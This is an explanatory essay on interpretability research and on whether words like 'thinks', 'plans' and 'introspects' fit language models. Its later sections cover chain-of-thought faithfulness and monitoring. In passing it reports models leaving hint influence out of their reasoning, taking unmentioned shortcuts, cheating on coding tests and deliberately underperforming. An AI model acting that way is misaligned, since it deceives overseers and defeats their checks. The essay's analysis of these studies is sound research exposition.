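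A feature can seem neater than it is if researchers look only at the examples that activate it most strongly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. But it still makes sense to start with the strongest activations, because the weaker ones can have little effect on a model's predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero in the parts of an Alibaba model that they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

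A person or model labelling a neuron may miss what it does by looking only at the text that activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely in two settings, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John. Hacking and the New Testament look unrelated in the activating text, but the connection appears in what the neuron adds to the output. Cammarata's team had the same trouble with the Titanic neuron. Some of its activations seemed to have nothing to do with ships because the team's tool looked only at the words before. The team then realised that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was the next word.

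A stranger example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is also active in some academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model was about to predict the year. The journal started in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The citations alone would hardly have suggested the label "addition", but the swap makes it believable.

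Some tests of a label on new text are harder than others. Tigges and colleagues gave their descriptions of neurons to a judge model, which predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which rarely has anything to do with a specific topic like Colorado. Telling passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a harder test. One of their Colorado neurons also has a rare second role involving "tornado", which the label "Colorado" would miss without losing much accuracy. In one harder test, they removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back values that a judge had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73 percent of the repairable damage. In another, a model wrote text from the description alone, and the text made the neurons more active than anything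 in a collection of ten billion tokens.

Interventions have their own weakness, because researchers often have to make them unusually strong. To make Haiku produce a synonym of "small" when the prompt asked for the opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their value in an ordinary request for a synonym, so the result is weaker evidence of what the features do at their usual strength. Researchers may also be tempted to choose whatever label fits the result. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their labels before they measured the effects, and they still call the short labels "very rough interpretations".

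### Dallas, Texas, Sacramento

In their introductory example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the whole sentence from its training text, or it might first identify the state and then the state's capital.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the parts of the model that contain its neurons. The substitute has 30 million features and approximately reproduces what those parts compute. The researchers then traced which features raised or lowered which others as the model produced "Austin", and grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features raise "Texas" features. The "Texas" features and a group the researchers labelled "say a capital" both raise the "say Austin" features.

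The diagram describes a substitute model and is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features were active for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

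No such experiment was done for latitude and longitude. If the answer came entirely from memorising the sentence about Dallas, changing "Texas" should not have produced the capital of California.

Lindsey and colleagues report most of the limits of this result. The model also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so it doesn't depend on "Texas" alone. "Suppressing" features meant pushing them below zero, which is more drastic than switching them off. Swapping in a place that isn't an American state sometimes took a stronger push. And their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the intermediate step is probably not a product of their substitute model, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they studied the same kind of question, found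 small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and could change the answer by altering them.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

The other well-known case in the study is the couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. They had expected the model to improvise, writing word by word and picking a rhyme when it got to the end of the line.

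The early activity might have had no effect on the output, so the researchers tested what it did. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both candidate words and activated a feature for "green", the likely ending became "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The same change at any other token had no effect. The features also influenced the middle of the line. They helped produce "like", which sets up a comparison to a rabbit, and suppressing them changed this part of the sentence to suit "habit".

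The researchers then injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In one poem, injecting "rabbit" gave a line ending in "hare", which suggests that the feature stands at least partly for the animal, not just the word.

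"Plans" seems a fair word for this. The model represents more than one possible ending before it gets there, and the words in between depend on which one it selects. But the planning covers only a single line of verse, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model improvised the rest or their method missed the plan.

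Anthropic published a summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), on the same day. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "activates features corresponding to candidate end-of-next-line words", while the summary says that Claude "thinks of possible rhyming words in advance". Further down the page, the summary says that Claude began thinking of such words, but puts "thinking" in quotation marks without explaining why.

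The technical paper also uses such language. One heading is "Do Models Think in English?", but the text below it is about features. Haiku mostly uses features that are active for several languages, with English as the default for output. When the researchers write that the model reasons "in its head", they explain in a note that they mean the computation before each token, not reasoning that the model writes out. A reader can therefore replace the phrase with something checkable. In the summary, the finding about languages becomes "Claude sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages", and the reader has to guess what "thinks" means.

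Still, three other problems distort the summary more than the mental verbs do, and removing every "thinks" would fix none of them. The summary leaves out that planned words turned up in only half the poems. It describes the model as combining facts about Dallas "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", although the researchers found a shortcut operating at the same time. It also describes the features in the Dallas example as representing "Dallas is in Texas", when the paper's label is just "Texas". Chalmers's distinction between a concept and a proposition applies here, since a feature for Texas doesn't represent a proposition about Dallas.

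### A ladder of verbs

These cases suggest an order for the verbs researchers use most. Each verb in the table expresses a stronger claim than the one above it and needs an additional kind of evidence.

| Verb | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| correlates with | The activations vary with some property of the input by more than chance would explain | Activations in Mistral that are similar for neighbouring towns |
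| encodes | Someone can read the property from the activations on new inputs, and controls show that the result doesn't come from the prompt's wording or from the probe | The rough location of a place in Llama-2-7B |
| uses | Changing the activations to stand for something else changes the output to match | California in place of Texas, which gives "Sacramento" |
| plans | The activations stand for a later output before the model reaches it, and changing them alters the steps on the way as well as the ending | "Rabbit" at the line break |

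Some of the boundaries are soft, and "uses" in particular comes in degrees. The case for saying that a model uses a concept is stronger if the same activations serve several purposes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in this set, the model can go on to France's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the whole set, Claude still chatted normally but lost its more complex abilities. This justifies "uses" in a strong sense for some tasks, but also shows that the model can produce plenty of fluent language without the set.

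Gurnee and colleagues took the name "global workspace" from a theory of human consciousness and describe their method as a window into a model's "thought processes". They limit their claim to what the representations do and take no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic also published outside commentary, including from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the version of the theory that inspired the work. Inviting such responses seems a good practice for anyone who borrows a term.

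Labels can also imply more than the evidence supports. By default, Haiku declines to answer factual questions, and a group of features that Anthropic labels "known answer" suppresses this default for familiar people such as Michael Jordan. When researchers activated these features for "Michael Batkin", a name the model didn't recognise, it claimed that he plays chess. The same mistake can occur without any intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The "known answer" features are then active even though the model doesn't know the answer. "Familiar name" would describe them at least as well, and it wouldn't suggest that the model had checked what it knows.

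"Thinks about" isn't on the ladder, because people use it for too many things. But one experiment gives it a measurable meaning. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while "thinking about" something unrelated, such as aquariums. He had already obtained a pattern of activations, v, that stands for aquariums. He compared it with the activations a on each token the model wrote, using the standard measure of whether two lists of numbers point the same way:

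similarity = (a · v) / (‖a‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity rose when the model was told to think about aquariums. It rose less when the model was told not to, but stayed slightly above the level for unrelated words, perhaps because the prompt contained "aquariums" either way. Promising the model a reward for thinking about aquariums raised the similarity as much as telling it to, while other positive and negative phrases containing the word had a weaker effect or none.

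"Claude thought about aquariums while it wrote the sentence" is then shorthand for a result that anyone with access to the model can check. It resembles what people ordinarily mean by having something on their mind while doing something else. It would rank no higher on the ladder than "encodes", because the experiment didn't require the model to do anything with the idea of aquariums.

### "Introspective awareness"

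A model's own account of its computation is often wrong. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and, in parallel, working out its last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one. It presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add in some other way.

The main purpose of Lindsey's study was to find out whether such reports are ever accurate. Asking the model isn't enough, because it has read countless descriptions of people examining their thoughts and can imitate them. So he put something into the activations that he could check the report against. For each of 50 words, he recorded the activations after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference, v, stands for the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it,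 asked whether it detected one, and changed the activations h at one layer to

h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the injection.

With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20 percent of the time. When Lindsey injected nothing, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make the model more likely to answer yes, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain its reports. In a successful trial, the model reported the injection before it had mentioned the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by rereading its own words. But when Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

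Lindsey defines introspective awareness by four criteria. The model's report of its state must be accurate. The report must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This influence must be internal and not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, before or while it reports it. For example, researchers might stimulate neurons that make a model say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" just because those neurons make it say the word. Its report would be accurate but would not show awareness.

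He acknowledges that the study doesn't show this last requirement directly. The yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence, because a tendency to say "love" isn't enough to answer whether there is an unusual thought. He calls the ability "functional" and "highly unreliable", allows that the mechanism may be shallow, and makes no claim about human-like self-awareness or experience. He also warns that much of what the models add, such as calling a thought "overly intense", may be made up.

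A published critique of the study found these limits careful but objected to the name. In people, introspection means thinking about one's own thinking, which the study supports only indirectly. The injected pattern also comes from outside the model's normal processing. The critic compared this to tapping someone on the shoulder and concluding from their reaction that they can feel their own heartbeat. "Injected signal detection" would describe the finding without suggesting self-knowledge. The critic also expected the press to read too much into the term. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* did mention the robots of *Westworld*, though it also reported the 80 percent failure rate.

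The comparison with a shoulder tap suits the main experiment, but it fits another of Lindsey's experiments less well. Researchers forced the model to answer a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. It usually replied that the word was an accident. But if they added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the answer, it tended to reply that the word was intended and give a made-up reason. Adding the pattern afterwards didn't have this effect. The model's reply about whether it meant a word therefore seems to depend on its earlier activations, even without any prompting about injected thoughts. This is still far from a person reflecting on their motives, and a fairly simple comparison between the word and an earlier prediction could produce it, but it does involve the model's ordinary processing.

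The strongest evidence about what the models detect comes from a replication, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, in which Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent answers at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. In Lindsey's study, it was one of the two most common wrong guesses when a version of Claude Opus 4 with different training reported a thought that nobody had injected.

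Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between the models' wrong guesses and the injected concept. If the models could partly read the concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "water" for "ocean". The two conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. On their account, a model guesses correctly because the injected pattern keeps pushing it towards the word. In another experiment, they had the model say the concept, such as "Bread", before they asked the question. This helped it name the concept far more than it helped it detect an injection, as one would expect if the two processes are separate.

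Their controls also partly support the critic. At many layers, a model injected with a thought was as likely to report that a different model had received one as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where this problem was small, in 29 percent of trials Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than either, so some of the effect remains after accounting for its tendency to agree, but less than the raw figures suggest.

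Lederman and Mahowald nonetheless keep the word "introspection". They point to an influential theory of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. On their reading, it holds that people genuinely sense that something is going on and then make up an account of what it is. If that theory is right, the objection that models merely detect an anomaly and invent the rest applies to people as well. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also uses both psychological and mechanistic terms. It attributes introspective awareness to "internal anomaly detection", and finds that this awareness comes largely from the later training that produces the assistant character.

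The researchers and the critic therefore agree on most of what happens. The claim that the model can detect that its activations have been altered is well supported, though it usually fails to do so. Whether to call this introspection depends partly on how human introspection works, which no experiment on Claude can settle. A title has no room to explain that. The 2025 web version opens by asking whether models are "aware of their own internal states", and the 2026 version asks whether they can "introspect on" them. Neither wording prepares a reader for "apple", though the newer one at least names an ability that the paper defines.

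### Does a neuron have one job?

Researchers who use any of these labels assume that it fits something in the network. For several years, most researchers thought that single neurons were the wrong place to look. Anthropic's announcement of an early sparse autoencoder, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, said that individual neurons "do not have consistent relationships to network behavior". In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could explain only about 1.7 percent of neurons, by its most generous measure.

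Cammarata now thinks the field misread the evidence. He and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire examined Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. They estimate that roughly 90 percent of these halves have one main job, another 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

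Cammarata readily admits that the figure depends on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were two jobs, but Cammarata counts such offshoots as part of the original job. That is reasonable for understanding how the neuron developed, but a label has to help readers predict what the neuron does now, and no short label covers both "iy" and "do it yourself".

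Shone and Dunlap asked the narrower question of how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's computation at the same moment. They found that this happens in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron could still do different things on different occasions. Their "John" neuron adds the same name for a hacker's tool and for an evangelist, and whether to count that as one job or two is a matter of taste. Tigges and colleagues, who are also at Goodfire, claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions that a short description can capture, not that every neuron means one thing.

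This is mostly good news for anyone deciding whether to trust a label, because a label on a neuron describes part of the model itself. The 30 million features in the Haiku study belong to a substitute trained to imitate the model. Labels on neurons also have practical value, which would be unlikely if they were only stories. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered the model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training.

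A researcher could label every neuron accurately and still be unable to say in a sentence what the neurons do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai's November 2026 reply to Cammarata, measures how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many. Any short description, such as "retrieves the capital of Texas" or "thinks about Texas", leaves out nearly all of them.

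The new findings also don't carry over directly to the geography findings in Mistral, because researchers use "neuron" for different things. Cammarata, Tigges, and Shone and Dunlap mean the units in the middle of each layer's main calculation, of which Mistral-7B has 14,336 per layer. De Sabbata and colleagues recorded 4,096 numbers per layer and called those neurons. Each of those numbers is a sum of contributions from many units, so there is much less reason to expect it to have a single role. The one that was high for New York State, Northern Ireland and southern Italy may have no better label than a list of those places.

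## Is the text a model writes before answering its thinking?

Many models write text in ordinary language before they answer, so researchers can read it without the special methods they need for a model's activations. Products often call this text "thinking". Google Cloud, for example, gives developers a "thinking level" setting for Gemini models and recommends the highest level for problems that need deep thinking. Whether the label is accurate depends on what the text does.

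### Only the answer counts

A model produces written reasoning token by token, like any other text. Writing down intermediate results can help because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before producing a token. If the question is 17 × 6 + 23 × 4, for example, a model that has written "17 × 6 = 102" can use 102 from the first layer onwards. Attention lets each layer use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, but a result that first appears in the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it down. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one cycle to the next.

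"Chain of thought" was originally a name for a way of writing prompts, as Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) recount in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* Users wrote out advice on how to solve a problem, and the model seemed to follow it. Developers now train models to produce such text without being asked. The best-known public example is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. During training, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and software checks only the final answer. In a simple version, an attempt earns a reward r of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its score is then

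score = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards for all the attempts at that problem. If two attempts out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a right answer after bad working counts for as much as a right answer after good working.

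The label probably stuck because the text looks like human scratch work, full of phrases like "hmm" and "wait a minute". DeepSeek's paper highlighted an "aha moment" in which R1 seemed to have a sudden realisation. But the readability is partly deliberate. An earlier version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese, and DeepSeek retrained it on curated English reasoning. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the retraining made its answers less accurate.

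Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop calling the text a model writes before answering "thinking" or "reasoning". They argue that nothing in the training guarantees that the text means what it appears to mean, so any sense a reader finds in it may be an accident of imitating human writing. They don't deny that the text helps models or that it sometimes makes sense to a reader. They make an exception for tool calls, such as search queries, because the software that receives them has to be able to interpret them. They also worry about users. In an experiment they describe, people who saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, trusted its answers more, whether or not the answers were right.

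One of their arguments goes too far. They write that "aha" can't signal a change in the model's internal state, because the model has no such state and its next step differs from the last only by one extra token of input. But features for "rabbit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku well before it wrote the word, so a word can reflect something that has already happened in the activations. Researchers could investigate whether "aha" ever does.

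### Knots and shopping lists

People who call the text "thinking" may mean that it helps to produce the answer, or that it reports how the model produced the answer. Either can be true without the other. A knot in a handkerchief can help someone remember to buy milk, though nobody could tell from the knot what it was for. The text could also report accurately how the model produced the answer without having helped to produce it. Most people probably imagine that written reasoning helps because of what it says, as a shopping list does.

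Researchers call written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), faithful if it accurately reports how the model reached its answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes text that is part of the computation from text that rationalises an answer the model has already reached. It also warns that even text the model relies on may omit some of what it computed. Despite this limitation, 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning in building a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model, according to an estimate in *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025). Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

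### The wrong maze

Some of the best evidence that text can help without reporting anything comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm called A-star had explored it, and a correct path. A-star keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the square n with the lowest value of

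f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), then at the start g is 0 and h is 1 + 2 = 3. The record lists squares with these two numbers as the algorithm adds them to its list or finishes with them. The rules are exact, so software can check every step of a record that a model writes. Nobody can do that reliably for pages of English.

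The researchers then trained another model on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the record from a different maze. This model also learned to write a record before its answer, but the record had nothing to do with the maze it was solving. The table shows how often each model found a valid path.

| Record in the training examples | Mazes of the kind in training | Caves dug by a random walk |
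|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

When the model trained on correct records found a path in a familiar kind of maze, its record was a valid search 97.7 percent of the time. The model trained on swapped records found slightly more paths, but none of its records for them was a valid search. It isn't clear why irrelevant records help so much. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than correct content. The extra tokens may also give the network more activations to compute with before it produces a path.

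The effect also appears in larger models. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained Qwen3 8B, an existing model with eight billion weights, on the mazes. Kambhampati and colleagues describe question-answering experiments in which models trained on incorrect reasoning with correct answers did better than models trained on correct reasoning.

So the fact that written reasoning improves a model's answers isn't evidence that the model uses the meaning of that reasoning. The model trained on swapped records had to learn to find paths without using their content, because a record from the wrong maze contains nothing about the right one. But the experiment can't show that meaning never matters, since a model trained on correct records might learn to use it. When the researchers swapped only some of the records, accuracy dropped, then recovered as the swapped share approached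 100 percent. They attribute the drop to inconsistency, but it could also mean that models use the content of the records when it is usually right.

In the same study, training that rewarded only the answer made a model better at solving mazes but worse at recording its search. After training on cave-like mazes with correct records, the model found a path in 56.2 percent of them. Further training that rewarded valid paths raised this to 89.1 percent, but the share of its successes with a valid record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. This measure is strict, because one faulty step makes a whole record invalid even though the model may still have relied on the other steps.

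### Changing a 2 to a 7

A more direct way to test whether a model uses what it has written is to change the text partway through and let the model continue. Jia and Mu (2026) did this with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions the model had answered correctly with at least three written steps, altered one step and deleted everything after it. They might change a 2 to a 7 in a sum or, in a biology question, insert a confident statement that the answer is the Golgi apparatus.

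On school maths problems, the planted error led to a wrong answer in only 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 22.3 percent on exam questions that test knowledge and 40.9 percent on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The maths errors were numerical and the others were verbal, but this does not seem to explain the difference, because 64.5 percent of the numerical errors that Jia and Mu planted in difficult arithmetic led to wrong answers.

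This fits the idea that a model can do easy sums without its written working but depends on the working for hard ones. It doesn't prove dependence, though, because a model that can't tell whether the Golgi apparatus is the right answer may accept a confident statement that it is, wherever the statement comes from. The figures can also understate how much the text matters. They leave out cases in which the model noticed the error and corrected it, for example by writing that the problem says 3, not 7, and it could hardly do that without using the text that contains the error.

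Jia and Mu also tested a small DeepSeek model specially trained to reason, and it followed planted errors much less often. Since the leading models now have such training, Gemma's percentages may not apply to them. The experiment tests only how the text affects the answer, and Jia and Mu say they make no claim about whether the text reflects the computation that produced it.

### The Stanford professor

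Checking whether written reasoning is faithful is difficult because researchers usually don't know what influenced an answer. They can get around this by adding an influence themselves. In the 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

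Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the method to 12 models with publicly available weights, including R1. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint towards the same wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed this option was correct. Another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that influence. The measure was

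faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

which came to 7,161 / 10,276, or 69.7 percent. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Size made little difference. The reasoning acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, the professor 53.9 percent, and the model's supposed earlier answer 35.5 percent.

These rates depend heavily on the method. R1 scored 74.8 percent here, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the criterion for acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A second method, which first searched the text for telltale phrases, gave 82.6 percent overall and 97.3 percent for hints that gave a professor's opinion. Much of that gap probably comes from texts that mention the professor without giving the professor's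 opinion as a reason for the answer.

Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer. With the hint about an earlier conversation, only 650 of 5,976 answers switched to the hinted option, fewer than with any other hint that added text. Accidental switches could make up a larger share of those cases, so the 35.5 percent figure may be low partly because the hint didn't influence some of the answers. But accidental switches are unlikely to explain every failure to mention the professor, since more than 2,000 answers switched with that hint.

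A keyword search found mentions of the hints in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence internally and "systematically suppress this acknowledgment". "Suppress" implies concealment, which the evidence doesn't establish. A short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out nearly everything in the reasoning, so "omit" would describe the finding better.

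Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints, though less often in models specially trained to reason. Training can also make reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

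### Reading it anyway

Written reasoning can be worth reading even when it is incomplete. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that most safety work doesn't require a record of every step. METR suggests thinking of the text as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. The notes someone makes during a long calculation can reveal a lot about it, even if they weren't meant to explain it.

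On this view, planted hints are an unfavourable test, because a hint gives the model an answer letter that it can copy without any written working. Breaking into a server takes many steps that depend on earlier results, so a model would find it much harder to do without writing anything relevant. Jia and Mu's results also support this view, since planted errors had more effect on harder tasks. They conclude, more gloomily, that on hard tasks an error spreads before anyone monitoring the text can intervene. But a person or program can usually read the text before acting on the answer.

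There is also direct evidence that reading this text sometimes exposes misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) cites research by Baker and colleagues in which monitors that read the written reasoning reliably caught frontier models cheating on coding tasks. It also cites a study that had mixed results in detecting models that deliberately underperform. In its own experiments, monitoring sometimes failed even when the model demonstrably needed the text to reach its answer.

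Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that a model did something than that it didn't. If a model writes that it will make the tests pass without fixing the program, someone should check the program. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the model didn't do this, and it is weaker still if training directly rewarded or penalized the written reasoning.

### "Thought for longer"

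"Thinking" still works as the name of a stage or a setting despite all these results, because users only need it to identify which part of the output is meant. The word becomes riskier when people draw conclusions from it.

Someone who writes that a model "thought for longer" about a question may mean only that it wrote more tokens, which is easy to check. Readers will probably take it to mean that the question was harder or that the model made more effort. Valmeekam and colleagues tested the link with difficulty by comparing the length of a model's record with the length of the A-star algorithm's search. On familiar mazes, longer searches nearly always came with longer records (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on an unfamiliar kind of maze the correlation was 0.02. Kambhampati and colleagues report that a similar model, given a grid with no walls between start and goal, often wrote an extremely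 long record, and in many cases reached its length limit.

Saying that a model "worked out the answer in writing" is a claim about what the text contributes, so whether it is true can depend on the task. The claim is reasonable for Gemma on difficult arithmetic, where changing a number in the text usually changed the result, but doubtful for Gemma on school maths. It is false for the model that wrote about the wrong maze.

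"This is what the model was thinking" is the least defensible use if it means that the text is a full account of how the model reached its answer. Young's models left out a known influence in about three cases out of ten, and nobody had trained them to hide it. "The model wrote that the professor was right" is safer, but it can still be wrong about a commercial product. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw reasoning, so the text shown under "thinking" may be a summary.

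## How common is this language in research papers, and does it steer the research?

The phrases discussed so far come from hand-picked papers. To measure how common such language is across a field, researchers need a definition precise enough for software to apply. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition on pronouns. English speakers normally use "he" or "she" for a person and "it" for a thing, so if "he" or "she" fits a sentence better than "it", the sentence probably describes its subject as if it were a person.

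### "He" or "it"

Their software finds each sentence that mentions a system, such as "the model", and deletes the mention. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that learned to fill in missing words, then gives a probability for every word that could go in the gap. The score is

A = log [P(he, she, him, her) / P(it, its)]

where each P adds up the probabilities of the pronouns in brackets and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the sentence is "The model struggles with place names", and RoBERTa gives the human pronouns 0.02 in total and the others 0.01. Then A is log 2, or about 0.69. Any score above zero means that the human pronouns fit better, so this sentence would count as anthropomorphic. Most sentences are nowhere near that. In a random sample, the average score was −3.28, which corresponds to "it" being about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she".

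In the example, the other 0.97 of the probability goes to words that the formula ignores. This matters for plurals like "language models", whose natural pronoun is "they". The formula leaves out "they" because English uses it for both people and things, so the score for a plural depends on pronouns that barely fit the grammar. Cheng and colleagues report that the measure works for plurals anyway.

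They applied it to about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from arXiv, a site where researchers post their papers, and 55,000 from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on computational linguistics. Scores rose in both between 2007 and 2023, and papers on language models scored higher than others. Among the ten largest arXiv categories, however, scores rose only in machine learning, so part of the overall rise came from the growing number of machine learning papers.

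### 34 percent or under 30?

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) updates the figures by counting abstracts in which at least one sentence scores above zero for anthropomorphism. Among 158,847 arXiv abstracts in computer science that mention a system, network or model, the share rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024. For papers on language models, it rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent. In the ACL Anthology, it rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022. Interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems were among the topics with the highest shares there, and syntax was among those with the lowest.

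The arXiv percentages don't match their graph. All four fall outside the graph's axis, which runs only from 12 to 30 percent. The caption describes abstracts with more than one anthropomorphic sentence, which would give lower numbers, but the same caption covers the ACL graph, which matches the text. The version that Ibrahim and Cheng posted in May 2025 has the same percentages in the text, but its captions refer to "at least one" sentence, so comparing the versions doesn't show whether the text or the graph is right.

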